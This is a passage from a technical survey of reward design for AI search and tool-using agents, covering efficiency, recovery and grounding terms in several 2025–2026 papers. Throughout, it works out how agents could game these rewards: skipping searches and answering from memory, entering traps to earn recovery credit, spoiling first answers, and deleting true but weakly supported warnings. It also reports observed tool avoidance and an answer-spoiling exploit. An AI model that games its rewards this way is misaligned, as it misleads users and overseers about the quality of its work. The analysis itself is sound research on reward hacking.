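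### What TRACE pays for a shorter run

With a cost of 1 per action and no redundancy surcharge, the efficiency formula that Chen and colleagues published for TRACE becomes

E = (1 + 0.05 ln T) / (1 + ln T),

where T is the number of actions. The final answer counts as an action, so an agent that answers from memory takes one action and an agent that searches once takes two. The figures below are arithmetic from the formula, not results of a training run. The last column shows how much the utility rises if the agent takes one action fewer and nothing else changes.

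| Actions | Efficiency | Gain in utility from one action fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | none |
| 2 | 0.61 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.5% |

The incentive to cut actions is weakest in long runs, where waste is most likely, and strongest when cutting means giving up the agent's only search. An agent gains 8% in utility by removing ten useless actions from a 20-action run, but 28% by dropping its single search and answering from memory.

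The grounding term counteracts this only for very short runs, even though an answer without a source loses its evidence score. On a task without traps, an unsupported answer from memory has a utility of 0.71, as in the earlier example. A correct answer with perfect evidence has a utility of 0.78 if it took two actions, 0.71 if it took three and 0.67 if it took four, and searching, opening a page and answering already takes three.

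The correctness gate doesn't prevent the trade either. Wrong answers earn nothing, but the agent can accept more of them in exchange for a higher reward on the right ones. Suppose cognitive quality is always 1. An agent that is right 80% of the time in ten actions has an expected utility of 0.8 × √0.338 = 0.465. One that is right 60% of the time in two actions has 0.6 × √0.611 = 0.469. Training on the utility would slightly favour the second agent, although it makes twice as many mistakes. The exponent on efficiency determines how much accuracy the agent can give up for fewer actions. At 0.1 instead of 0.5, the two-action agent would have to be right about 75% of the time to match the other.

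TRACE's penalty for redundant actions is meant to distinguish wasted actions from useful ones, but it has little effect. Suppose one agent runs nine different searches, each bringing it closer to the answer, and another runs the same search nine times. If both then answer correctly with equal cognitive quality, the second agent's utility is only about 4% lower.

The extra penalty is also easy to avoid. It applies only when two actions in a row bring no information gain, and any gain above zero counts. An agent never incurs it if every second search returns results that are 0.001 more similar to the true answer. Rewording a query can produce such a gain by chance, and so can adding a guessed answer to the query. Meanwhile, the formula usually treats a second source that confirms the first as redundant, because it resembles the answer no more closely than the page the agent has already read.

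Lower action costs make the incentive much stronger, because efficiency grows without limit as the total cost of a run falls towards about 0.37. At 0.15 per action, which is within the range that the published averages imply, efficiency is 0.79 for ten actions, 2.19 for four and 5.24 for three. An agent that is right 31% of the time in three actions would get the same utility as one that is right 80% of the time in ten. With two actions, the total cost is below 0.37, so efficiency is negative and the utility is not a real number.

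Capping efficiency at 1 would remove the extreme values. It would also help by ending the reward for going from seven actions to three, because at 0.15 per action, every run of three to seven actions would get full marks. The developer would still need a rule for runs with negative values.

### Penalties and tool avoidance

No published training run shows how the TRACE formula affects an agent, but several teams have trained search agents with other efficiency terms. An early example is OTC (2025), a reward that combines correctness with a penalty for tool calls. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent penalized heavily early in training may stop trying tools before it learns when they help, and settle into avoiding them. They did not test OTC, so this is an argument rather than a measurement.

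In *LightSearcher*, Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared their own search agent with one trained on OTC and reported that the OTC agent made fewer searches but gave worse answers. This fits the argument, but it doesn't show that the timing of the penalty caused the difference.

The clearest case of tool avoidance comes from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*. They wanted to train web agents that waste fewer tool calls, and their reward has the same multiplicative structure as TRACE:

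R = correctness × tool efficiency × token efficiency.

Both efficiency factors compare an attempt with the cheapest successful attempt at the same question. If C is the number of tool calls and C_min is the lowest number among the successes, the excess is

δ = (C − C_min) / C_min,

and tool efficiency is

2e^(−δ) / (1 + e^(−δ)).

The successful attempt with the fewest calls scores 1, an attempt with twice as many calls scores 0.54, and one with three times as many scores 0.24. Token efficiency works the same way but uses the length of the text the model writes instead of the number of calls.

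The team first trained Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, to imitate successful, efficient runs. It then applied GRPO with either the full reward, the reward without the efficiency factors, or the reward without the correctness gate. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tool-call rounds on four benchmarks. XBench-DeepSearch tests open-ended web search, and HLE consists of very hard expert questions.

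| Agent | XBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0%, 15.0 rounds | 2.9%, 25.8 | 33.9%, 11.6 | 0.9%, 25.8 |
| After imitation | 74.0%, 13.4 | 30.9%, 65.5 | 66.5%, 24.5 | 25.9%, 27.9 |
| GRPO without efficiency factors | 78.0%, 15.5 | 33.9%, 74.1 | 64.1%, 25.4 | 28.3%, 31.1 |
| GRPO with the full reward | 77.0%, 10.9 | 32.8%, 47.2 | 69.9%, 20.1 | 27.8%, 19.5 |
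| GRPO without the gate | 44.0%, 1.4 | 0.7%, 0.2 | 13.6%, 0.07 | 12.4%, 1.2 |

Without the gate, the agent almost stopped using tools. On GAIA, it made about one call for every 14 questions, and its accuracy fell below that of the original model. Xie and colleagues describe its answers as immediate and vacuous. But it still wrote about 4,200 tokens per question on GAIA and 7,400 on BrowseComp, so it seems to have cut back on searching much more than on writing.

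With the gate, the efficiency factors mostly removed waste. The full reward cut tool calls by 21% to 37% compared with GRPO without those factors. Accuracy was 0.5 to 1.1 points lower on three benchmarks and 5.8 points higher on GAIA. It didn't clearly fall more on hard tasks than on easy ones. It fell by 1.1 points on BrowseComp, which requires the longest searches, and by 1.0 on XBench-DeepSearch, where the agent was right more than twice as often. The team averaged three evaluations but reported only one trained agent for each reward, so these differences of about a point could be noise.

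Results for a stronger starting agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, were better still. GRPO with the full reward cut its tool calls by 22% to 51% from the level after imitation, and accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.9 points on all four benchmarks. No run for this agent left out the efficiency factors, so the gain in accuracy may come from reinforcement learning in general. Simply telling the original Tongyi-DeepResearch to avoid irrelevant information and repeated checks cut tool calls by at most 12% and lowered accuracy on every benchmark, by 0.9 to 3.7 points.

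### When the cheapest success is a guess

Comparing an attempt with others at the same question makes the penalty for extra calls smaller on hard questions. If the successful attempt with the fewest calls took ten, ten extra calls reduce SlimSearcher's tool efficiency from 1 to 0.54. If it took 50, they reduce it only to 0.90. A formula like TRACE's, which uses only total resource use, can't make this distinction.

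However, the shortest successful attempt may be short because the agent was lucky. Suppose four attempts at a question produce one correct answer with few calls, two correct answers with three times as many calls, and one wrong answer. Leaving token efficiency aside, the rewards are 1, 0.24, 0.24 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.67, −0.35, −0.35 and −0.98. Training discourages the two longer attempts about a third as strongly as the wrong one, even though they are correct. The developer wants this if the extra calls were wasted, but not if the short attempt skipped a check and happened to be right.

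The worst case is a correct guess without any tool calls, which makes C_min zero. The formula adds a tiny constant, for example 0.00000001, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An attempt with a single search then has an excess of 100 million and a tool efficiency of practically zero. Under the formula as written, one lucky guess cancels the reward for every researched answer in its group. The trained agents still searched a lot, which suggests that such guesses were rare in training or that the software handles them differently.

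Lan and colleagues also penalised only calls beyond a number that had already been enough. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. For each training question, the software records n, the smallest number of searches that has produced a correct answer at any point in training so far. A later correct attempt with m searches has the tool score

e^(−0.75 × max(0, m − n)),

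and a wrong one has a tool score of zero. The reward is half this score plus half the F1 score, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. An answer counts as correct if its F1 score is at least 0.8.

A fully correct answer thus earns 1.0 with the minimum number of searches, 0.74 with one extra search and 0.61 with two, but never less than 0.5. Any answer that counts as correct earns at least 0.4 (half of 0.8), which is more than any other answer can earn. In SlimSearcher's reward, by contrast, a correct but inefficient answer can earn close to zero.

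The recorded minimum can only fall, so one lucky guess without a search sets it to zero permanently. With 12 attempts per question in each of ten passes through the data, the agent tries every question 120 times. If 2% of those attempts were lucky guesses, 91% of the questions would have a minimum of zero by the end. From then on, the reward would count every search on those questions as excess.

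LightSearcher's behaviour after training is consistent with this, but doesn't prove it. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, it averaged fewer than one search per question, so it must have answered some of them without searching. ReSearch, an agent trained on outcome rewards, averaged more than two. LightSearcher still scored higher on this dataset, so many of the searches it skipped were probably unnecessary for getting the answer right. The scores don't measure whether its answers still rested on evidence.

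### The same penalty with and without guidance

Lan and colleagues added two aids during training. Every five steps, a language model compared good and bad runs and wrote advice about searching. The agent's prompt included this advice and an example of a successful run. The team tested the effect of removing these aids, the penalty, or both on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, another dataset whose questions need several documents.

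| Training | F1 | Judge model's score | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aids, no penalty | 51.3 | 63.1 | 2.16 |
| No aids, penalty | 49.3 | 58.1 | 1.03 |
| Aids, no penalty | 54.5 | 65.3 | 2.06 |
| Aids and penalty | 54.1 | 64.2 | 1.62 |

Without the aids, the penalty halved the number of searches and lowered the score from the judge model by 5.0 points. With them, it removed about a fifth of the searches and lowered the score by 1.1 points, which is small enough to be sampling error. The penalty therefore removed necessary work when the agent had no aids, but mostly waste when it had them. The advice apparently helped the agent recognise when it needed to search, information that a number at the end of the run doesn't provide. But each result comes from a single variant, and the comparison covers only one of the team's four test sets.

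The penalty may also have hurt performance on hard questions. On three of the test sets, LightSearcher searched more on questions it got wrong than on those it got right. This is the usual pattern, because hard questions need more searches and are answered wrongly more often. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, LightSearcher searched less on questions it got wrong (1.26 searches, compared with 1.34 on those it got right). ReSearch made 2.39 searches on the questions it got wrong. Lan and colleagues suggest that LightSearcher cuts its search short when questions are exceptionally difficult, and they present this as efficient. It could equally mean that the agent gave up too early. If LightSearcher had cut only wasted searches, it would have matched ReSearch's score on MuSiQue, but it scored slightly lower.

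### Reducing the penalty on hard questions

Chen, Tang and colleagues designed their reward to protect these questions. Their method, EAPO, makes 16 attempts at each question and bars tools in at least two of them. With ordinary training, very few attempts avoid tools, so the attempts provide little evidence about whether the question needs tools.

The penalty then depends on how many attempts fail. If d is the share of wrong attempts, c is the number of tool calls and c_min is the lowest number among the correct attempts, the software multiplies the reward of an attempt by

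d + (1 − d) × e^(−(c − c_min)).

The penalty doesn't apply to attempts without tool calls. For a correct attempt with two more calls than the minimum, the multiplier is 0.89 if only two of the 16 attempts are right, so the extra calls hardly matter, but it falls to 0.24 if 14 are right. The penalty stays small while the agent is still learning to solve a question, which addresses the concern about strong penalties early in training.

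The weakness is that a question can be easy only because the agent searches. Suppose 13 attempts find the answer with two searches each, one guesses it without tools, and two are wrong. The guess sets the minimum number of searches to zero, and d is only 2/16, so the researched answers get 0.24 and the guess gets 1. With GRPO's usual calculation, the advantages are about +3.6 for the guess, −0.1 for each researched answer and −1.3 for each wrong one. A more reliable search strategy makes the question look easier, which increases the penalty on searching.

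In the experiments, this didn't make the agent avoid tools in general. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy for the mathematics competition AIME and F1 for the other datasets. The agent could search Wikipedia and run Python code.

| Test | GRPO | EAPO |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 54.4, 2.62 calls | 54.1, 1.99 calls |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 45.0, 2.95 | 58.6, 1.71 |
| MuSiQue | 32.1, 3.10 | 33.1, 2.46 |
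| Bamboogle | 55.6, 2.80 | 60.4, 2.17 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3, 0.93 | 30.0, 1.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3, 0.83 | 26.6, 0.93 |

On MuSiQue, which has the hardest search questions, the agent made 21% fewer calls and scored slightly higher. On the AIME problems, it made slightly more calls and solved more problems. The design is meant to produce this pattern, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.7 points means two more problems solved.

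EAPO also gives extra weight to tokens the model was unsure of in correct attempts and to tokens it was confident about in wrong ones, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the penalty, but comparing EAPO with and without the penalty does. On HotpotQA, adding the penalty reduced the calls from 3.49 to 1.99 and raised F1 from 51.2 to 54.1. But plain GRPO reached 54.4, so the penalty may only have repaired damage from EAPO's other changes. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the penalty raised accuracy from 87.6% to 90.0% with almost the same number of calls. Without the token weights, the agent made only 1.48 calls on HotpotQA and F1 was 51.4, another case in which the version with the fewest calls gave worse answers.

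Chen, Tang and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty and found that a moderate one improved performance, while a very large one could reduce it. They note that existing benchmarks consist mainly of hard questions and that a proper test of unnecessary tool use would need questions ranging from easy to hard. Without such a test, an agent that has learned to answer easy questions directly can be hard to distinguish from one that searches less on every question.

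### Agents that search too little

The SlimSearcher table shows that an agent can also search too little, whereas all the rewards so far are designed for agents that search too much. The original Qwen3-30B made 26 rounds of tool calls per question on BrowseComp and got 2.9% right. Imitation training raised this to 66 rounds and 30.9%. On GAIA, the rounds and the accuracy both roughly doubled. An efficiency reward applied to the original model would have discouraged the extra tool calls it needed. After imitation training, though, Xie and colleagues could remove more than a quarter of the BrowseComp calls without losing accuracy.

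*SearchArt* (2026), a technical report by Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team, describes a reward that discourages both extremes. The reward for the number of turns is an addition to the rewards for a correct answer and for valid tool calls. With the published settings and a limit of 100 turns, it works as follows:

| Turns | Turn reward |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Rises from −1 to 0 |
| 10 to 20 | Rises from 0 to 1 |
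| 20 to 70 | 1 |
| 70 to 80 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| 80 to 100 | Falls from 0 to −1 |

Between 20 and 70 turns, another search doesn't change this term, so the agent has no incentive from it to drop a check. Below 20 turns, the reward increases with additional work, even when the question doesn't need it. An agent that correctly answered the Utzon question in four turns would get −0.84, and padding the run to 20 turns would raise that to 1. The team reduced this problem by training on difficult questions, after removing or deprioritizing those that a baseline model could answer from memory. The same reward would not suit a mix of easy and hard requests.

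The turn reward also doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong answer after 30 turns earns the full amount. Training ignores groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, so the turn reward is never the only signal. In mixed groups, though, some wrong attempts still earn more than others because of their length.

The trained 27-billion-parameter agent scored 70.1% on BrowseComp, compared with 61.0% for its base model, and its average number of turns rose from 34.1 to 37.6. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, the score rose from 62.1% to 74.4% and the average number of turns from 17.2 to 18.5. The extra turns came mainly in the longest runs, so hard tasks got more effort. On BrowseComp, the median stayed at 20 turns, while the 90th percentile rose from 81 to 98.8.

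These results provide little evidence about the effect of the turn reward itself. *SearchArt* compares the agent before and after imitation and reinforcement learning together, and includes no test without the turn reward. The base model's BrowseComp score comes from its developer's report, while the team measured the new score itself. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the team measured both, the gain was smaller, from 58.4% to 63.5%. During reinforcement learning alone, the average number of tool calls fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The increase in tool calls over the base model therefore probably came from imitation, as in SlimSearcher, and reinforcement learning then reversed some of it.

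*LexiHorizon* (October 2026) goes further and gives agents a capped bonus for more searching. A bonus for extra steps encourages step inflation, as in Zhao and colleagues' film-editing experiment. The cap removes the reward for searching beyond a certain point, but an agent can still earn the full bonus with useless searches.

Whether a developer should penalize or reward searches depends on whether the agent starts out searching too much or too little. One way to check before training is to run the agent with different search limits. If halving the limit hardly changes its accuracy, there is waste to remove. If accuracy rises with a higher limit, as it did for Pu and colleagues' AppWorld agent, a penalty would probably remove useful work. The answer can differ between easy and hard questions, and it can change during training, so a term that was right at the start may later need a smaller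 weight or the opposite sign. Even when a penalty is appropriate, a strict limit can do harm, as Abdelaziz and colleagues' experiments with a no-slack budget suggest.

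## Robustness terms: rewarding recovery from errors

Users want cheaper runs for their own sake, but they value a recovery only after the agent has made a mistake, and they would rather it made none. If training rewards recovery, an agent can therefore earn that reward by making a mistake and then fixing it.

### What TRACE counts as a recovery

TRACE's robustness score falls as the average delay between a planted trap and the next information gain increases. An information gain is an observation closer to the true answer than any before it. The score is 0.90 for an average delay of one step, 0.61 for five and 0.37 for ten. With a grounding score of 0.8, recovering in one step instead of ten raises the utility by 21% if nothing else changes.

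The formula counts any gain over the best similarity so far as a recovery, however small, and whether or not the agent noticed its mistake. In the earlier worked example, the agent searched for Peter Hall and the Pritzker Prize right after the trap page, and the results had a similarity of 0.28, just below the best so far of 0.30. The stored answer mentions the prize, so slightly different results about Hall and the prize could have reached 0.31. The formula would then have recorded a one-step recovery while the agent still believed that Hall was the architect.

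The opposite error occurs when the agent encounters the trap late. Suppose it has already read the prize's page on Utzon, with a similarity of 0.80, and then opens the page about Hall. It immediately rejects that page and answers correctly, but the formula counts no recovery because no later observation has a similarity above 0.80. Recoveries are easiest to earn at the start of a run, when the agent has found little and almost any relevant page raises its highest similarity so far.

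Averaging delays over traps also lets an agent raise its score by opening an extra trap page just before a gain. Suppose an agent falls into a trap and makes its next gain ten steps later, for a score of 0.37. If it opens a second trap page just before the search that brings the gain, the delays are 11 steps and 1 step, which average 6, and the score rises to 0.55. In a 15-action run with a cost of 1 per action and a grounding score of 0.8, the extra page raises the utility by about 7%, even counting the added action (but ignoring redundancy surcharges).

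### Runs without a trap

The formula gives no robustness score for a run in which the agent meets no trap, so a developer has to choose a score. The table shows how three choices affect cognitive quality, the average of grounding and robustness, for an agent with a grounding score of 0.8.

| Rule for runs without traps | No trap | Trap, recovery in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness is 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
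| Robustness is 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Only grounding counts | 0.80 | 0.85 |

If trap-free runs score 1, the agent does best by never meeting a trap. Avoiding misleading pages is good, but the agent can't always recognise them in advance, so it may learn to stay with a few familiar sites and miss evidence that only appears elsewhere.

If trap-free runs get a default score of 0.5, entering a trap on purpose and leaving it immediately raises the utility by about 14%, before accounting for the extra action. Some incentive to do this remains whenever the default is below 0.90. Above that, avoiding traps scores higher than even the fastest recovery.

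Scoring trap-free runs on grounding alone would fix an earlier problem, because an unsupported answer from memory would get a cognitive quality of 0 instead of 0.5. But the agent could raise that to 0.45 by visiting a trap and recovering in one step.

Chen and colleagues' published results don't show which rule they used for trap-free runs. Under the formula, a run with a trap can score at most 0.90, yet Gemini's average robustness on TRACE-Core is 0.93. Trap-free runs must have raised the average. Since four-fifths of the tasks have no trap, this requires a default score of about 0.94 for those runs, and no agent's average should then fall below about 0.75. But the ReAct agent's average is 0.70. No fixed default fits both figures, unless the ReAct agent solved tasks with traps more often than tasks without them. Perhaps the software averaged only over runs with traps and counted a recovery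 on the next step as a delay of zero.

### The trap subset as a check

A useful robustness score should be higher for agents that keep more of their accuracy when they meet traps. Chen and colleagues compared two agents on TRACE-Core and on the 100 tasks that all contain traps:

| Agent | Robustness score | Correct on TRACE-Core | Correct on trap tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Robust" | 0.81 | 62.5% | 41.3% | 21.2 points |
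| "Brittle" | 0.65 | 58.8% | 38.1% | 20.7 points |

The agent with the higher robustness score lost slightly more accuracy in absolute terms, but it kept 66% of its original accuracy, compared with 65% for the other agent. Chen and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that the score adds detail that accuracy misses. The score does separate the two agents, but the higher score didn't correspond to better protection against traps.

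This is weak evidence against the score too. With 100 tasks, the gap between two agents' accuracies has a standard error of about 7 points, so a half-point gap could easily be chance. The trap tasks are also more complex, averaging 4.2 compared with 3.5 on TRACE-Core, so the traps may have caused only part of either drop. A better test would run each agent on the same questions with and without the traps.

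The score might miss retained accuracy partly because it measures how fast an agent recovers, while how often it recovers may matter more. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate websites and desktop applications. On desktop tasks shared by three models, the median recovery took two steps for each model. But on the shared tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. A score based on median recovery time would have rated these models equally.

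### Why recovery goes with success

In the same study, 727 runs contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Complete recovery therefore looks like a promising target for training.

Recovery and task success are connected partly by definition. The researchers counted an error as recovered once the agent had removed either the error or the obstacle it created for the task, and an agent that completes a task has usually removed such obstacles.

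The groups also differ in how many errors they contain, because a partial recovery requires at least two errors, while a complete recovery or no recovery requires only one. Runs with partial recovery therefore probably include more hard tasks, which may explain their low success rate. Stronger models may also both recover more often and complete more tasks.

Even if recovery helps, rewarding the share of errors an agent recovers from would change which errors it makes. An agent that makes one serious mistake and never fixes it has a recovery rate of 0%. If it also types into the wrong field three times and corrects itself each time, its rate rises to 75%, although the task still fails.

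Duan and colleagues also found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. In 79.4% of the same-type recoveries, they needed no more steps than before. An agent could therefore earn recovery bonuses most reliably by repeating a mistake it already knows how to fix. A correctness gate would withhold the bonus from failed runs, but it wouldn't stop an agent from adding harmless mistakes to successful ones.

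### Paying for a better second answer

Training a model to correct its answers raises the same problem in a simpler setting. In SCoRe (Kumar et al., 2024), the model answers a question, is told that the solution might contain an error, and answers again. A reward for improvement alone would encourage the model to give a wrong first answer and then correct it.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, reimplemented the method and describe how it tries to prevent this. Training has two stages:

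- **First stage:** Only the second answer earns a reward, 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written, so the model has to learn to revise without changing how it starts.
- **Second stage:** Both answers earn 1 if correct. The second also earns a bonus of 10 × (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers. The KL penalty is ten times weaker.

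In the second stage, two correct answers earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 11. Changing a correct answer to a wrong one earns −9. If p and q are the probabilities that the first and second answers are correct, the expected total is

p + q + 10(q − p) = 11q − 9p.

If training credits the first answer with this whole total, the model can raise its reward by making the first answer worse while keeping the second equally good. The point awarded for a correct first answer is much too small to offset the bonus. The only safeguards are then the KL penalty, the habits the model learned in the first stage, and the fact that a good first attempt usually helps with the second. If training credits each answer only with its own reward, it gives the model no incentive to get the first answer wrong.

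In Abbasloo and Cheng's experiments, the accuracy of first answers, averaged over nine benchmarks, rose after SCoRe training from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. But Qwen3-8B didn't get better at defending its correct answers against counterarguments. It gave up a correct answer on 12.2% of all questions, compared with 10.3% before training.

### Learning to judge a challenge

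Abbasloo and Cheng developed a method meant to teach a model when to change its answer. The model answers a question, then argues against its answer in response to a separate prompt. It then judges whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer. Training doesn't reward the opposing argument, so it doesn't encourage the model to argue weakly against itself.

A correct first answer earns 1, a correct final answer normally earns 1, and a correct judgment earns 0.4. The program deducts 0.5 if the model abandons a correct answer, or if it rejects a correct challenge and ends up wrong. When the first answer and the challenge are both wrong, a correct final answer earns 2, because the model has to find a new answer.

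Under these rules, a model that is right throughout earns 2.4. A model that starts wrong and ends right also earns 2.4 if the challenge it faces is wrong, but only 1.4 if the challenge is correct. Deliberately getting the first answer wrong therefore never raises the reward, but the rules don't penalize it when the challenge is wrong.

Abbasloo and Cheng report that the exploit of spoiling the first answer occurred in their own code. They checked in several ways whether it explained their results. First-answer accuracy didn't fall when they compared versions at the same point in training. Final answers matched the challenger's 69.3% of the time when training rewarded only the first answer, but only 39.3% to 41.9% of the time when it also rewarded the judgment. Badly formatted answers, another possible way to exploit the reward, stayed below 2% in almost all versions.

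Average accuracy can stay stable while the model spoils its answers to a few questions and improves on others. The researchers acknowledge a larger gap in their checks, since a model that rejects correct challenges would pass all of them.

The trained models did become more stubborn. The table shows how often they ended with the correct answer when exactly one side was right, averaged over 17 challengers.

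| Model | Own answer right, before → after | Challenger right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% → 88.9% | 84.1% → 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 25.1% → 89.5% | 93.2% → 55.4% |

The models kept far more of their correct answers but accepted far fewer valid corrections. Accuracy after a challenge rose by 12.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.4 for Gemma-2 9B, so the net effect was positive on this test, but it might not be for a research agent whose first guess is often wrong and whose sources are usually right. The experiments also cover only questions with checkable answers, and the model responds to arguments instead of searching for evidence.

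### Faults the agent doesn't control

A developer can build difficulties into the environment and reward only the result, not the recovery. For the research agent, the software could insert the misleading page about Hall into the search results of every attempt and reward only the answer "2003". The agent would gain nothing from visiting extra misleading pages, and it could no longer avoid this one by choosing familiar sites. It could still avoid the page by answering from memory, so the developer would still need to check its evidence.

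Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, used a similar approach to train customer-service agents to cope with broken tools. Each tool call has a 40% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or an outdated value, with at most five faults per run. In some runs, the software also blocks a tool permanently, so the agent has to switch to another. In others, it blocks every route to a solution, and the agent should stop and pass the problem on.

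The reward contains no bonus for recovering, but it isn't a pure success reward either. A completed task earns

efficiency × repetition factor.

Efficiency is 1 for up to 12 steps, then falls by 0.02 per step to a minimum of 0.3. The repetition factor falls to 0 after four identical calls. A failed run can still earn up to 0.3 for completing some of the required actions. Without this partial credit, all attempts would have earned the same reward on 38% of the training tasks.

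During training, the agent's prompt included guidance about which tools could replace each other, when to retry, and how often runs had recovered from each kind of fault. The table shows success rates on 402 new tasks for a 4-billion-parameter model tested with and without this guidance.

| Agent | No faults | Faults | Faults, with extra alternative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
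| Original model with guidance | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained model | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained model with guidance | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the standard tools, training alone added 6.3 points under faults, and the agent performed about as well as before when nothing went wrong. The guidance alone added 16.8 points. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with smaller gains. Each trained model comes from a single training run, and the reward also included efficiency and partial credit. The results show that an agent can learn to handle faults without a recovery bonus, but not how much a reward for success alone would have achieved.

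The agents attempted the same tasks with and without faults, so retained accuracy is easy to calculate. The original model kept 31% of its fault-free success rate, the trained model 41%, and the trained model with guidance 64%. This comparison avoids the difference in difficulty that makes TRACE's trap test harder to interpret.

An agent trained on simulated faults can learn to exploit the way they are generated. The software allows at most two random faults in a row on the same tool, so a third call always works unless the tool is permanently blocked. An agent could learn to retry twice without understanding the error. It could also use up the five faults on unimportant calls and then do the real work with reliable tools, although the penalty for long runs discourages this. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested the trained agent with other fault limits, including three in a row, and with guidance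 it still beat the original model by about 20 points or more, so its advantage doesn't depend on one exact limit.

Rewarding only success also gives the agent no reason to stop when a task is impossible. The team left out a reward for stopping because it could encourage agents to give up too early. They relied on instructions in the prompt instead, and don't claim that the agent learned when to stop from the reward.

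Success rewards teach recovery only if some attempts recover. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs in the household game ALFWorld, where a program can calculate the shortest remaining solution. In 59% of the failures, the agent had made a mistake that lengthened that solution or made the task impossible. The first such mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, and the agents did not recover in the remaining turns.

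Most of these mistakes were repairable. The researchers replayed 72 failed runs of Qwen3-8B from the first such mistake. Without help, 8% succeeded. This rose to 59% when they replaced the mistake with the right action, and to 58% when they left the mistake in place but supplied the right actions for the next two turns.

Their training method therefore adds direct instruction to the success reward. A teacher model reads each run, picks out likely mistakes and suggests better actions for those turns and the ones that follow. The agent learns to produce these actions without the teacher's help. It gets no bonus for recovering, so it has no incentive to make mistakes just to recover from them. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way recovered more than three times as often as one trained with a standard form of teacher guidance. But the method depends on the teacher locating mistakes accurately.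 In about 78% of failed ALFWorld runs, at least one mistake it picked was within a turn of one that the program had identified. The open web has no such program to check the teacher's choices.

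## Grounding terms: rewarding claims backed by evidence

An agent can raise its share of supported claims without getting better at using evidence, either by dropping claims that lack support or by adding ones that are easy to support. Grounding still looks easier to reward than recovery, because anyone can open a cited page and see whether it supports a claim.

### What TRACE pays for a weak claim

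TRACE's grounding score is the geometric mean of the claims' entailment probabilities. Suppose an answer makes nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.01. The score is

G = (0.95⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10) = 0.60.

If the agent deletes the weak claim, the score rises to 0.95. With full marks for robustness, that raises the utility by about 10%.

Deleting a weakly supported claim raises the score just as much when the claim is true as when it is false, because the score has no term for what an answer leaves out. The user is better off without a false claim. But suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the weak claim is a warning about a rare interaction that only one small study reports. If the warning is true, deleting it makes the answer worse and possibly dangerous. The correctness gate can catch the deletion only if the warning is in the part of the answer that the judge compares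 with the stored answer.

The agent could instead look for better evidence. Suppose two more actions raise the claim's probability to 0.95. Grounding is then 0.95, the same as after the deletion, but the run is longer. If the run originally had ten actions at a cost of 1 each, utility rises by about 8%, compared with 10% for the deletion. TRACE therefore rewards finding the evidence, but slightly less than dropping the claim, which is also certain to work.

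Even a fairly well-supported claim can lower the score. Adding a tenth claim at 0.80 reduces it from 0.95 to 0.93, because any claim below the geometric mean of the others lowers the overall score. Apart from what the correctness check requires, the highest-scoring answer makes only the best-supported claim. An agent can also keep an unsupported claim and reduce its effect by adding trivial claims, since a weak claim counts for less in a longer answer.

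In their appendix, Chen and colleagues calculate how strongly the score reacts to the probability Pₖ of one claim:

∂G/∂Pₖ = G / (N × Pₖ).

This grows without limit as Pₖ approaches 0, which they present as protection against invented claims. In training, it would also amplify noise. If the weak claim's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.71, although the evidence doesn't support the claim in either case. Slightly rewording the claim could cause such a change.

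The agents' average grounding scores on TRACE-Core range from 0.80 for the ReAct agent to 0.97 for Gemini. Chen and colleagues don't report how many claims the answers contain, so a high average could come from careful research or short answers.

### VeriScore as a reward

The closest documented case of using such an evaluation score as a reward comes from Meta. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first posted in August 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give long answers to factual questions. The model wrote from memory, with no search tool or sources to cite, so the reward depended on whether its claims were true.

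The team checked the claims with VeriScore (2024), a method for evaluating long answers. A language model extracts the checkable claims from an answer, the software searches Google for evidence on each one, and a language model decides whether the results support it. If F of T claims have support, the answer's precision is F/T. The original program takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training, so the team ran its steps in parallel and reduced the time to less than five seconds.

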